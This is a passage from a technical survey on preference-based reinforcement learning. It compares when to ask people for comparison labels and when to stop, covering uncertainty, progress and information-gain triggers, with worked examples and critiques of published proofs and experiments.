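The practical advantages of asking once are clearer. Ten people working in parallel could provide 1,400 labels, PEBBLE's largest budget for Walker, in about 7 to 12 minutes, and they wouldn't have to come back later or wait while the policy trained. Engineers could then adjust the policy's training without keeping anyone on call. They could also reuse the same recordings to teach a different task, because REGIME doesn't use a particular reward to choose them.

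### When does each approach work?

REGIME's guarantee depends on having the right features. If the reward model in the example had only $x$ as a feature, comparisons of 0 and 10 degrees with 30 would produce a downward-sloping line, and Walker would learn to stand still. More labels on the same pairs wouldn't fix this. A neural network can learn its own features, but then there is no fixed list of features to check coverage against before labelling starts.

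Asking people throughout training can work even when the reward model has the wrong shape. Fresh labels near 5 degrees would give the straight line an upward slope, and fresh labels near 15 degrees would give it a downward one. If the system also dropped its old labels, as Christiano and colleagues did on Atari, the policy could settle around 10 degrees even though no single line fits the true reward. However, people have to be available whenever the policy changes.

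The second requirement for asking once is that exploration can reach the important behaviour before there is any reward to guide it. This is plausible in a small simulator, but random movements are unlikely to produce a good walking gait. REGIME avoids this problem by assuming a procedure that can learn the environment well enough to plan exploration. Zhan and colleagues compare their framework to PEBBLE, which also explores first, but PEBBLE's exploration is far less capable than the procedure REGIME assumes, and it continues to collect labels from people throughout much of training.

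Demonstrations are a more practical way to cover good behaviour early. Ibarz and colleagues had policies imitate an expert player before asking people for any comparisons. In the game Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations produced better results than 6,800 without them. They still collected labels throughout training, so demonstrations reduced the number of labels needed but didn't remove the need to keep collecting them.

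Asking first also makes sense when the system has only a fixed set of recordings, because waiting won't provide newer ones. *OPRIDE* (2026) selects informative queries from such a dataset, learns a reward model from the replies, and uses it to score the recordings before training the policy. Distribution shift is still a risk, because the policy may come to prefer actions that the recordings barely cover.

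For a policy that learns by acting, an adaptive schedule has to track how recent the labelled clips are as well as how many labels it uses. A system could use 1,000 labels on old clips, or ask only about new clips and still run out of labels too soon. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, QPA initially learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, then stopped improving after labelling ended. It did better when Hu and colleagues gave it more labels and spread them over the whole run. However, they changed both at once, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

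The number of training steps since the last session is also a poor measure of how fresh the clips are. If the policy has barely changed in 20,000 steps, new clips will look much like the old ones. But if it has just learned a new way to move, clips from 5,000 steps ago may already be out of date.

This affects when a system should stop asking people for labels. While Walker leans between 0 and 5 degrees, its reward model ranks every pair correctly, so a rule that ended labelling once predictions became accurate would end it just before the policy reached the leans that the model gets wrong. Pausing instead would save labels and still let the system ask again at 10 or 20 degrees.

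## Which measurements can tell the system to ask now?

A system that pauses labelling needs a measurement to decide when to resume. Most proposals use one of two triggers. With an uncertainty trigger, the system asks people for a label when their earlier labels don't settle which of two clips they would prefer. With a progress trigger, it asks for labels when the policy has stopped improving.

### Asking when plausible rewards disagree

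Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give an uncertainty trigger and prove how many labels it needs. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes, like REGIME, that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Each round of PR-LSVI has four steps:

1. Fit the weights to the labels collected so far, then add random noise, so that the policy sometimes tries behaviour whose value is still uncertain.
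2. Plan a policy for the noisy weights and record one full attempt at the task. Record another attempt by the previous round's policy.
3. Draw two sets of weights at random from those that the labels leave plausible, and calculate how much they disagree about the reward gap between the two attempts. Repeat this many times and take the average.
4. Ask a person to compare the attempts if the average disagreement is above a threshold, $\epsilon$. Otherwise, go on to the next round without a label.

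Let $v$ be the difference between the two attempts' total features, and let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the two sets of weights. PR-LSVI draws both from a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with covariance $\sigma^2 \Sigma^{-1}$. It asks for a label if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|v^\top(\theta - \theta')|\,\right] > \epsilon$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the same kind of matrix that REGIME keeps, a record of the feature differences already covered, and PR-LSVI updates it only when it asks for a label. For a normal distribution, the left-hand side works out as

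$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

This is about $1.13\sigma$ times the score that REGIME uses to choose pairs. REGIME selects the pair with the highest score, whereas PR-LSVI compares the score with a threshold, so it can also skip labeling the pair.

For the Walker that controls only its lean, suppose the features are $x$ and $x^2$, $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. While the policy produces attempts at 0 and 5 degrees, the average disagreement starts at 0.63 and drops below 0.1 after 125 labels, so labelling pauses. If the policy then leans 10 degrees, comparing that attempt with one at 5 degrees gives a disagreement of 0.52, and labelling starts again.

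Wu and Sun compare the newest policy with the previous one because two attempts by the same policy become more alike as its behaviour settles. They also describe PbTS, a version for rewards that aren't weighted sums, which draws whole reward models from the range that fits the labels. This range is hard to calculate for neural networks, so they cite earlier work that approximates it by training several networks on random resamples of the data. The trigger then measures ensemble disagreement on the reward gap instead of the predicted probability. For example, three reward models that give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 imply reward gaps of 2.2, 0 and −2.2, and any two of these gaps differ by 2.9 on average.

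### What fewer queries cost

Raising the threshold saves labels but lets more mistakes through. Wu and Sun measure the mistakes by regret, which adds up how far both policies' rewards fall short of the best possible over all $T$ rounds. They set $\epsilon = T^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1/2. Leaving out everything except the dependence on $T$, they prove that

$$\text{regret} \sim T^{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{queries} \sim T^{2\beta}$$

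For 10,000 rounds, this gives:

| β | Threshold ε | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

Cutting regret by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many labels. At $\beta = 1/2$, the bound allows a query in every round, so the trigger may not save any labels. Wu and Sun cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in the worst case.

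The missing constants are large. The full bound on queries contains $d^4$, which is 10,000 for a task with only ten features. With that factor, the 100 queries in the table become a million, for a run with 10,000 rounds. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting how the number of labels changes with the threshold, but not for estimating how many labels to plan for. The paper has no experiments showing how many the algorithm needs in practice.

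### A trigger for language models

Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove a limit on queries that doesn't grow with the length of training. In each round of their algorithm, APPO, a prompt arrives and the system picks two answers, one at random and one that looks best under an optimistic estimate of the reward. It measures the same quantity as PR-LSVI and asks for a label if

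$$\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v} > \Gamma$$

If the score is at or below the threshold $\Gamma$, the system leaves the policy and $\Sigma$ unchanged. If it is above, the system replaces the best-looking answer with one drawn from the current policy, asks a person to compare the two, and updates the policy.

The number of queries is limited because each label reduces the remaining novelty. Adding $vv^\top$ to $\Sigma$ multiplies its determinant by $1 + v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, so a pair that passes the test typically multiplies it by more than $1 + \Gamma^2$. This exponential growth can't continue for long, because the determinant can grow only as a power of the number of labels when the features have a limited size. With ten features, $\lambda = 1$, and feature differences no longer than 1, at most 112 pairs can be labelled if every one scores above 0.5, even in an endless run. With a threshold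 of 0.25, the limit is 704.

A lower threshold is safer, and how low it has to be depends on $\Delta$, the smallest gap in reward between a best answer and any worse one. Ji and colleagues prove that a threshold proportional to $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms, keeps regret to the order of $d^2/\Delta$ and queries to the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$. This result is consistent with Wu and Sun's trade-off because their worst case includes tasks whose gaps shrink as the run gets longer.

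However, the developer has to know $\Delta$ to set the threshold, and the bound is again too loose to use as a budget. Ji and colleagues note that the smallest gap in UltraFeedback, one of their datasets, is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 features, $d^2/\Delta^2$ would be 4 million, while the dataset has about 62,000 pairs.

### How ADPO saves labels

A large language model doesn't have a short list of fixed features, so Ji and colleagues replace the matrix in their practical version, ADPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO instead treats an answer's reward as how much more likely the model has become to give that answer since training began:

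$$r(x, y) = \beta \left( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant unrelated to the exponent in Wu and Sun's bounds. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels when we compare two answers.

ADPO asks for a label if the two answers' rewards differ by no more than a threshold, $\gamma$. In its main test, $\gamma$ was 1.3, so the system asked unless the model gave one answer more than a 79% chance of being preferred. For the remaining pairs, it trained the model on the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were human labels.

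This trigger is cruder than the one in APPO. A small gap can mean either ignorance or a real near-tie, and Kaufmann and colleagues warned against confusing the two. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for APPO doesn't cover ADPO.

ADPO was tested on two 7-billion-parameter models. The benchmark average in the table covers TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and two tests of common-sense reasoning. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the answers to 80 open-ended questions.

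| Model | Training | Labels | Benchmark average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta | None | 0 | 59.79 | 6.39 |
| Zephyr-Beta | DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 |
| Zephyr-Beta | ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | None | 0 | 61.13 | 5.59 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | DPO | 6,751 | 64.67 | 5.72 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | ADPO | 3,652 | 67.24 | 6.51 |

ADPO used 74% fewer labels than DPO on Zephyr-Beta and 46% fewer on Zephyr-Gemma. Its benchmark average was about three points higher on both, mostly because of TruthfulQA. On MT-Bench, it did slightly worse than DPO with Zephyr-Beta and better with Zephyr-Gemma.

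Before training, every answer has the same implied reward, so the system asks about every pair. On Zephyr-Beta, it produced only 24 pseudo-labels in the first 50 training steps. After step 200, it pseudo-labeled about 52 of the sixty-odd pairs in each step. Most of the queries therefore came early, as in a decaying schedule, although nobody had set a decay rate.

Much of the saving depends on the pseudo-labels. When Ji and colleagues discarded the pairs the model was confident about, instead of training on its predictions for them, Zephyr-Beta needed 34,000 labels rather than 16,000, and its benchmark average was 62.90, almost the same as with DPO. Training on a prediction tends to widen the reward gap that produced it, which makes the model more confident and leads to fewer queries. The fall in queries is therefore only partly evidence that the model has learned what people want.

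Ji and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against the dataset's real labels. Of the 43,904 that Zephyr-Beta had produced by step 950, 76% were correct, so more than 10,000 were wrong. The system made pseudo-labels only for pairs on which the model was more than 79% confident, so at least 79% should have been correct if the model's probabilities had been accurate. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the real labels. The model's benchmark scores rose despite the wrong pseudo-labels.

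ADPO may do more harm to other abilities when it uses fewer labels. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ji and colleagues tested the model on GSM8k, which contains school mathematics problems. It scored 27.9 before preference training and 29.7 after DPO with all 62,000 labels. With ADPO, it scored 28.5 using 32,000 labels, but only 20.4 using 16,000. The 16,000-label version scored best on TruthfulQA, so an average could hide the loss in mathematics. The 2025 version doesn't include GSM8k. It also trains all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, so the loss might not happen there.

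Both versions used datasets that already had labels, so "asking" meant looking up a stored label. The answers were also written in advance, not by the model in training. These experiments therefore show how many labels the trigger can save on a fixed set of pairs, but they don't test whether it detects when a policy starts doing something new, which was the problem with Walker. Ji and colleagues also point out that asking people during training could be slower than collecting a large batch of labels at once.

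### Close calls and full batches

Another trigger depends only on the options the system is about to choose between. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) proposes this in an algorithm called warmTSOF, and Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), includes the underlying method. The algorithm addresses a bandit problem, in which the system repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a numerical reward. The system starts with a small set of old comparisons and can request new ones at a fixed cost.

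In each round, warmTSOF draws a plausible set of reward weights and finds the two actions with the highest estimated rewards. If those rewards differ by less than a threshold, it requests a comparison between the actions, updates its estimates and takes the action that now looks best. Otherwise, it takes the top action without asking. This avoids requesting labels for actions that the system is unlikely to choose. But when two actions really are equally good, the rule can keep requesting comparisons between them, even though the choice hardly affects the reward.

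*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) proposes a threshold that depends on the cost of a comparison, the labeller's reliability and the data so far, but leaves the formula for later analysis. The only test is preliminary and uses ten actions, 20 old comparisons and 300 rounds.

All of these rules decide on one pair at a time, so a person who has to answer could be interrupted at any moment. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect the pairs in a batch and use a trigger to determine when it is full.

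Their algorithm, LRPO-OD, keeps a matrix of covered feature differences, like the others, but provisionally adds every new pair as if it already had a label. The batch ends when

$$\det(W_t) > (1 + C)\,\det(W_{\text{last}})$$

where $W_t$ is the matrix now, $W_{\text{last}}$ is the matrix from the last update, and $C$ is a constant. The determinant serves as a measure of information gain. In the experiments, $C$ was 1, so a batch ended once the determinant had more than doubled. The system then chooses the most informative pairs in the batch, stopping early if a few of them raise the determinant as much as labelling every pair would. People can answer these queries in parallel, after which the system refits the reward model.

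Under this rule, sessions get further apart because each new pair adds less to what the matrix already covers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the number of sessions grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With ten features and the bound's other constants set to 1, the limit is about 100 sessions in 10,000 rounds and 133 in 100,000. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also spaces its sessions further apart, but on a schedule fixed before training. In LRPO-OD, the gaps depend on the recorded clips, so the next session can come sooner if the policy suddenly finds new behaviour.

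The algorithm was tested on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, with a program simulating the preferences. Each version ran ten times, for 30 rounds with five pairs per round, so asking about every pair would take 150 labels per run. Asking in every round, asking in batches, and asking in batches with pair selection all did about as well as training on the true reward. Pair selection gave the best results and used far fewer labels. Batching alone reduces interruptions but still asks about every pair, so the saving in labels comes from pair selection. The test is a mild one because the rule was designed for long runs and this task needs at most 150 labels.

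### Asking when learning stalls

A progress trigger checks whether training is working and ignores the reward model's uncertainty. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) describe one called SPARQ in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. When SPARQ triggers a query, a simulated teacher supplies a corrective action rather than a comparison, and the robot carries out that action instead of its own. But the timing rule could also work for preference queries.

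SPARQ has four settings. The worsening threshold is how far performance must fall to justify a query. Patience is how many time steps can pass without improvement. The cooldown is the minimum wait after a query, and the budget is the total number of queries allowed. At each time step, the system does the following:

1. It chooses an action and estimates recent progress, such as the change in average return or in the distance to the goal.
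2. It checks whether the cooldown has ended and any of the budget is left. If not, the robot carries out its own action.
3. If a query is possible, it asks when performance has fallen by more than the worsening threshold or hasn't improved for as long as patience allows.
4. After a query, it subtracts one from the budget and restarts the cooldown.
5. It updates the policy, using the task's reward plus a term for the correction, minus a small charge for each query.

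Suppose the worsening threshold is 2 points, patience is 100 steps, the cooldown is 50 steps and the budget is 20 queries. If average return falls from 50 to 47, SPARQ asks immediately and then waits at least 50 steps. If return stays at 47, it asks again once 100 steps have passed without improvement. The published algorithm doesn't reset the patience count after a query, so from then on it would ask about every 50 steps until return improved or the budget ran out. During a long stall, SPARQ therefore behaves like a fixed schedule whose interval is the cooldown.

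Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested it on a simulated UR5, an industrial robot arm, which had to pick up a cube from a random place on a table. They compared SPARQ with never asking, asking at random with a fixed probability, and asking at every step. After 50,000 training steps, the results were:

| Rule | Success rate | Share of budget used | Queries per success | Return minus query costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
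| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Ask at every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ succeeded as often as constant querying with half as many queries. But random querying did too, with slightly fewer queries than SPARQ and a slightly higher return. The experiment shows that help is useful and that the robot doesn't need it at every step, but not that timing the help by progress works better than timing it at random.

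Muraleedharan and Anamika J H say the task was too simple to show a difference. The robot only has to know the cube's two coordinates, the distance to the goal clearly shows its progress, and training is stable, so help is about equally useful whenever it comes. They still prefer SPARQ because it kept its query rate low and steady, without bursts that could tire a person. They expect it to be more useful on harder tasks, but haven't tested this.

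The figures in the table support their explanation. Asking at every step took only 1.33 queries per success, so a typical attempt must have lasted one or two steps. Each action names a target position for the arm, so one good action can almost complete the task, and the timing of a query hardly matters. The budget can't have mattered much either, since even constant querying used only about a quarter of it. A fairer test would need longer attempts and a budget small enough to run out.

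SPARQ also sent occasional queries after the robot had mastered the task. The patience rule can't distinguish a robot that succeeds every time from one that is stuck, because neither is improving. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest switching off queries once the success rate has stayed high for a while. That works if the system can count successes, as it can when a cube is either in the gripper or not.

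### When the trigger doesn't fire

Most preference-based learning has no such count, and a progress trigger that uses the reward model's own score instead can fail. Walker's linear reward model gives higher scores the further the robot leans, so the trigger would never start a query, even as the true reward collapsed. The reward models that Ibarz and colleagues froze in their Atari experiments could have caused the same failure.

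The learned score is also a flawed measure of progress because each feedback session changes the reward model. The average score can jump or drop even if the policy behaves as before. A progress trigger would have to score old and new clips with the same version of the reward model, or the model's last update might set it off.

Uncertainty triggers can also miss Walker's problem. Suppose the reward model's only feature is $x$ and the other settings are unchanged. After 124 comparisons of 0 and 5 degrees, the average disagreement is below the threshold of 0.1. The policy then starts to lean 10 degrees. Comparing 5 with 10 degrees gives the same feature difference as comparing 0 with 5, so the disagreement is also the same and the system doesn't ask. If the lean keeps growing by 5 degrees a round, the policy can reach 30 degrees without any new labels. PR-LSVI plans its policy from scratch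 in each round, so it would probably jump far enough to set off the trigger, but neural network policies usually change more gradually.

With $x^2$ as a second feature, the trigger did fire, so its measure of uncertainty is valid only if the features are right. The measure also depends on which pairs people have labelled, not on what they replied. $\Sigma$ would be the same whether the next 50 replies all contradicted the reward model or all agreed with it. ADPO's measure does respond to replies, but also to the model's own pseudo-labels. Ensembles of neural networks don't need a fixed list of features, but the networks can still all make the same mistake.

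A system learns only from the queries it makes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for digital assistants that decide when to offer help. The assistant gets feedback when someone rejects a bad suggestion, but if it stays silent, it doesn't find out whether the person needed help. Likewise, a reward model that is confidently wrong about a kind of clip won't trigger the queries whose labels would correct it.

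Changes in what people want are especially hard to detect this way. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a user whose preferences change during a run while their requests look as clear as before, so nothing in the requests suggests a need to ask. It proves that an assistant that never uses feedback after acting will make errors in proportion to the length of the run, while one that updates after its first error following each change will make errors at most in proportion to the number of changes. A trigger that uses only the clips has a similar problem to the first assistant, because the clips stay the same when the person's preferences change.

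A simple safeguard is to have people label a few random pairs, including ones for which the reward model has high confidence. For ADPO, 200 randomly chosen high-confidence pairs would have been enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 18% to 30%, while adding about 1% more labels. A developer could then raise the threshold or stop training on pseudo-labels. Random querying may therefore have a benefit that the robot arm experiment didn't measure, because it keeps checking pairs the system wouldn't otherwise ask about.

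### Watching the policy change

In both of Walker's failures, the policy moved away from the behaviour that people had judged. A trigger could measure this shift directly with the policy likelihood that Hu and colleagues used to diagnose out-of-date queries. After each session, the system would record how likely the current policy is to take the actions in the newly labelled clips. It would request another session when that likelihood had fallen far enough. Walker's policy at 10 degrees would be unlikely to repeat the actions from clips at 5 degrees, so the trigger could fire even if the learned score were rising and the reward model's uncertainty were low.

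The system could schedule query sessions by how much the policy has changed instead of by the number of training steps. This would cause some unnecessary sessions, because a policy can change in ways that people don't care about, such as starting each stride with the other leg. It would also miss cases where people change their minds while the policy stays the same, so random checks would still be useful.

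Heo and colleagues already combine policy likelihood with a measured trigger in PoLiCER, but that trigger only resets the reward model, which then relearns from the labels it already has. If those labels all come from leans between 0 and 5 degrees, the relearned model will have no more information about a 20-degree lean than the old one had. Adding that information would require a new feedback session along with the reset.

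## When is another comparison no longer worth its cost?

Every feedback session takes up someone's time, and at some point the answers stop being worth it. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for when to stop. The system estimates how much it would learn from each possible query and subtracts the query's cost. It stops asking when the result is negative for every query.

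### Measuring a label in bits

Like REGIME and PR-LSVI, their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The weights, $\omega$, are unknown, so the system keeps a probability for each plausible set of weights and updates these probabilities after every reply.

Entropy, written $H$, measures how uncertain the system is. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If something has two possible outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, its entropy is

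$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The information gain from a query $Q$ is the amount by which the reply, $q$, should reduce the system's uncertainty about the weights:

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_q\left[H(\omega \mid q, Q)\right]$$

The same quantity can also be written in terms of the reply:

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\right]$$

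Here $H(q \mid Q)$ is the system's current uncertainty about the reply. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's preferences were known exactly, because people answer close comparisons inconsistently. Information gain is therefore the uncertainty that more labels can reduce, which Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to separate from the randomness in people's answers.

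The three reward models from earlier gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person would prefer the first clip. If the three models are equally plausible, a label provides 0.35 bits of information on average about which one is right. If all three had given 0.5, the label would provide none. No comparison of two clips can provide more than one bit on average.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to learn how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference, so the information gain is low. As the system narrows down what a person wants, more of the remaining questions are like this one, so the gains tend to fall as labels accumulate.

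The stopping rule is to end labelling when

$$\max_Q \left[\, I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \,\right] < 0$$

where $c(Q)$ is the cost of the query, also in bits. It can reflect how long the person takes to answer, how many similar questions they have already seen, or how hard the clips are to interpret.

### An example with two possible rewards

Suppose a person wants Walker to lean either 10 or 20 degrees, and the system assigns each angle a 50% probability. It can show the person clips of both, and their answer matches their actual preference 90% of the time.

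Before the first reply, the system can't predict what the person will say, so its uncertainty about the reply is 1 bit. The person's inconsistency accounts for $h(0.1)$, or 0.469 bits, of that. The query's expected information gain is the difference, 0.531 bits.

If the person picks 10 degrees, the probability that 10 is right rises to 90%. The probability that the next reply is also 10 degrees is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The entropy of that reply is 0.680 bits, so the next query is expected to provide only 0.211 bits of information.

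| Replies so far | Probability that 10° is right | Value of the next query (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.531 |
| One for 10° | 90% | 0.211 |
| Two for 10° | 98.8% | 0.030 |
| One for each | 50% | 0.531 |

If each query costs 0.1 bits, the system stops when the first two replies match. If they conflict, they cancel out, and it keeps asking until one answer leads by two. This takes 2.4 labels on average, and the leading answer is right 98.8% of the time. A fixed budget of two labels would end in a tie 18% of the time.

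A higher penalty per query makes the system stop sooner, with less certainty. At 0.25 bits per query, it makes one query and accepts a 10% chance of being wrong, and at 0.6 bits it makes no queries.

The calculation depends on knowing how reliable the person is, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the person. If this person were right only 70% of the time, two matching replies would be right 84% of the time, but the system would still calculate a 98.8% chance that they were right and stop asking.

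With the corrected model, the first query to the less reliable person is worth only 0.119 bits, which is less than its cost of 0.15 bits, so the system wouldn't ask them anything. The rule therefore sends fewer queries to unreliable people, even though it would take more of their replies to be sure of the answer.

### Does the proof work?

Bıyık and colleagues present the rule as a theorem that the system should stop if and only if the best query is worth less than it costs. One direction is easy to show, since asking a query worth more than its cost and then stopping is better than stopping now.

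For the other direction, they have to show that when no single query pays for itself, no longer series of queries does either. Their proof has three steps:

1. Take any series of queries. The total information is what the first reply provides, plus what each later reply adds to the ones before it.
2. Replace each of those amounts with what the same query would provide if the system asked it now, on its own. This can only raise the total, because on average earlier replies make later ones less informative. (The technical name for this property is submodularity.)
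3. Subtract the costs. No query in the series is worth more than the best one, and the best one has a negative net value. A series of $n$ queries is therefore worth at most $n$ times a negative number.

The proof's weak point is that its second step holds only on average. A particular reply can make the next query more informative. When the second Walker reply contradicted the first, for example, the value of another query rose from 0.211 to 0.531 bits. A system that receives replies one at a time can exploit this by continuing only when a reply makes another query worthwhile. The proof covers only series of queries fixed in advance.

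The following counterexample, which isn't in Bıyık and colleagues' papers, shows that the gap matters. Suppose the system thinks there is a 90% chance that the person's ideal lean is 0 degrees, a 5% chance that it is 10 and a 5% chance that it is 20. The person always picks the clip closer to their ideal. The system can ask two queries, at 0.47 bits each:

- Query A compares 0 with 10 degrees. The person picks 10 degrees with probability 0.1.
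- Query B compares 10 with 20 degrees. If the reply to A was 10 degrees, the reply to B is a coin toss. Otherwise it is certain to be 10 degrees.

| Plan | Information (bits) | Expected cost (bits) | Net value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only A | 0.469 | 0.470 | −0.001 |
| Ask only B | 0.286 | 0.470 | −0.184 |
| Ask both | 0.569 | 0.940 | −0.371 |
| Ask A, then B only if the reply is 10° | 0.569 | 0.517 | +0.052 |

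Neither query is worth asking on its own, so the rule stops. Asking both regardless of the replies is even worse, as expected from the proof. But the last plan gets all the information both queries can provide while usually asking only one. Stopping is therefore a mistake, and the "if and only if" is wrong.

The loss here is small, but it grows when one surprising reply makes several other questions useful. If a preference for 10 degrees made ten unrelated queries as informative as B, asking A first would be worth about 0.53 bits more than it cost, but the rule would still stop.

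The problem also arises in less contrived cases. With the earlier person who is right 90% of the time and a lower cost of 0.05 bits per query, the rule still stops when one answer is two ahead, because the next query is worth only 0.030 bits. Stopping there yields 0.905 bits for an average of 2.44 labels, a net value of 0.78 bits. Waiting until one answer is three ahead yields 0.985 bits for an average of 3.74 labels, a slightly better net value of 0.80 bits.

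The rule can stop too early, but if its model of the person is right, every query it makes is worth its cost. For a developer whose main worry is wasting people's time, stopping too early is better than asking too many queries.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) repeat the theorem and its proof in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, but they also say that information gain is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". The stopping theorem requires that no reply can raise the expected value of a later query, which adaptive submodularity would guarantee. They use this remark to explain why picking the most informative query each time has no performance guarantee, although the 2019 paper had claimed one, but they don't apply it to stopping.

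In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) nearly makes the same point again, noting that a guarantee for queries in which people rank several clips no longer holds once the system sees the replies as they come in. The stopping theorem appears unchanged in the same dissertation.

### New behaviour brings new queries

The theorem also assumes that the set of available queries stays the same. That was true in the experiments, where the system chose from 500,000 pairs of clips generated at random beforehand. In PEBBLE's training loop, queries can only compare clips that the policy has already produced.

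Suppose the system is deciding between two rewards for Walker's lean, the straight line $1.5x$ and the true curve $2x - x^2$. While the policy leans between 0 and 5 degrees, the two rewards make almost the same predictions. Both give the same difference in reward between 0 and 5 degrees, so comparing those two leans provides no information, and comparing any other pair in the range provides less than 0.001 bits. If each query has a cost of 0.1 bits, the system asks no queries.

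Later the policy reaches 20 degrees. The straight line gives the 20-degree clip an 82% chance of beating a 10-degree clip, and the curve gives it 27%. This query is worth 0.23 bits, so the system should ask it.

A negative result should therefore pause labelling while the policy is still learning. The system can redo the calculation whenever new clips arrive, which takes computing time but no human time. As with PR-LSVI's trigger, this works only if the curve is among the system's candidate rewards.

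### Tests with simulated users

Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule in four simulated environments: an abstract system of linear equations, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a machine that throws a capsule into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching for a target among obstacles. In each environment, they set the cost using 100 simulated users, then tested the rule on 100 others with random reward weights.

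The experiments used two kinds of query cost. One was the same for every query. The other was lower when the clips differed mainly in one feature, such as speed, because people may find such pairs easier to interpret.

The rule's score was information gain minus cost, summed over the run. In all four environments, and with both kinds of cost, the rule stopped with a score close to the best possible.

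This test is fairly easy to pass, because the total rises as long as the best query is worth more than it costs, which is what the rule checks. Stopping near the peak is almost guaranteed unless the gains often recover later. The result suggests that they rarely do in these environments, so the gap in the proof may not matter much when the set of clips is fixed and the reward has only a few features. Bıyık and colleagues didn't compare the robots' final behaviour with their behaviour after a fixed number of queries.

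They also ran a study with people, which compared two ways of choosing questions but didn't test when to stop asking them. Fifteen people took part in the driving and throwing tasks, and twelve worked with a real Fetch robot. Everyone answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, an older method that picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards. People found the information-gain questions easier.

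Volume removal would be a poor basis for a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives a pair of identical clips the highest possible score. Such a pair is always available, so the best score would never fall, even when the system had nothing left to learn.

In a separate study in the 2020 paper, 15 people trained a Fetch robot, and several complained about the wait of about 45 seconds for each new question. That is roughly ten times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took to answer one. Measuring a query's burden only by answering time would leave out most of what bothered these people.

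Comparisons also lose value sooner if the system starts with other information. In three simulations in the 2020 paper, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons taught the system as much as 20 to 35 comparisons did alone. Those runs used a fixed number of queries, so they don't show how much earlier the stopping rule would have ended them.

A more basic limitation is that bits measure knowledge about the reward, whether or not that knowledge affects what the policy does. The rule could call for a comparison to find out whether a person prefers a lean of 40 degrees to one of 50, even if the policy will never lean that far. The rule also requires someone to express the value of a person's time in bits, which is unnatural.

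### Stopping when the reward model settles

Some stopping rules don't require putting a price on each comparison. One is to stop when the reward model's accuracy on held-out labelled pairs levels off. But labelling those pairs also takes time, and detecting a small change in accuracy requires many of them. If the reward model is right about 90% of the time, 200 test labels measure its accuracy only to within about four percentage points.

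Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2009), in *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, decide when to stop labelling without collecting extra labels to make that decision. They developed their method for classifiers, which sort examples such as pieces of text into categories. After each round of labelling, they run the new model and the previous one on a large set of unlabelled examples, called the stop set. If the two models make nearly the same predictions, the latest labels have changed the model very little, and more labels may not change it much either.

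They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

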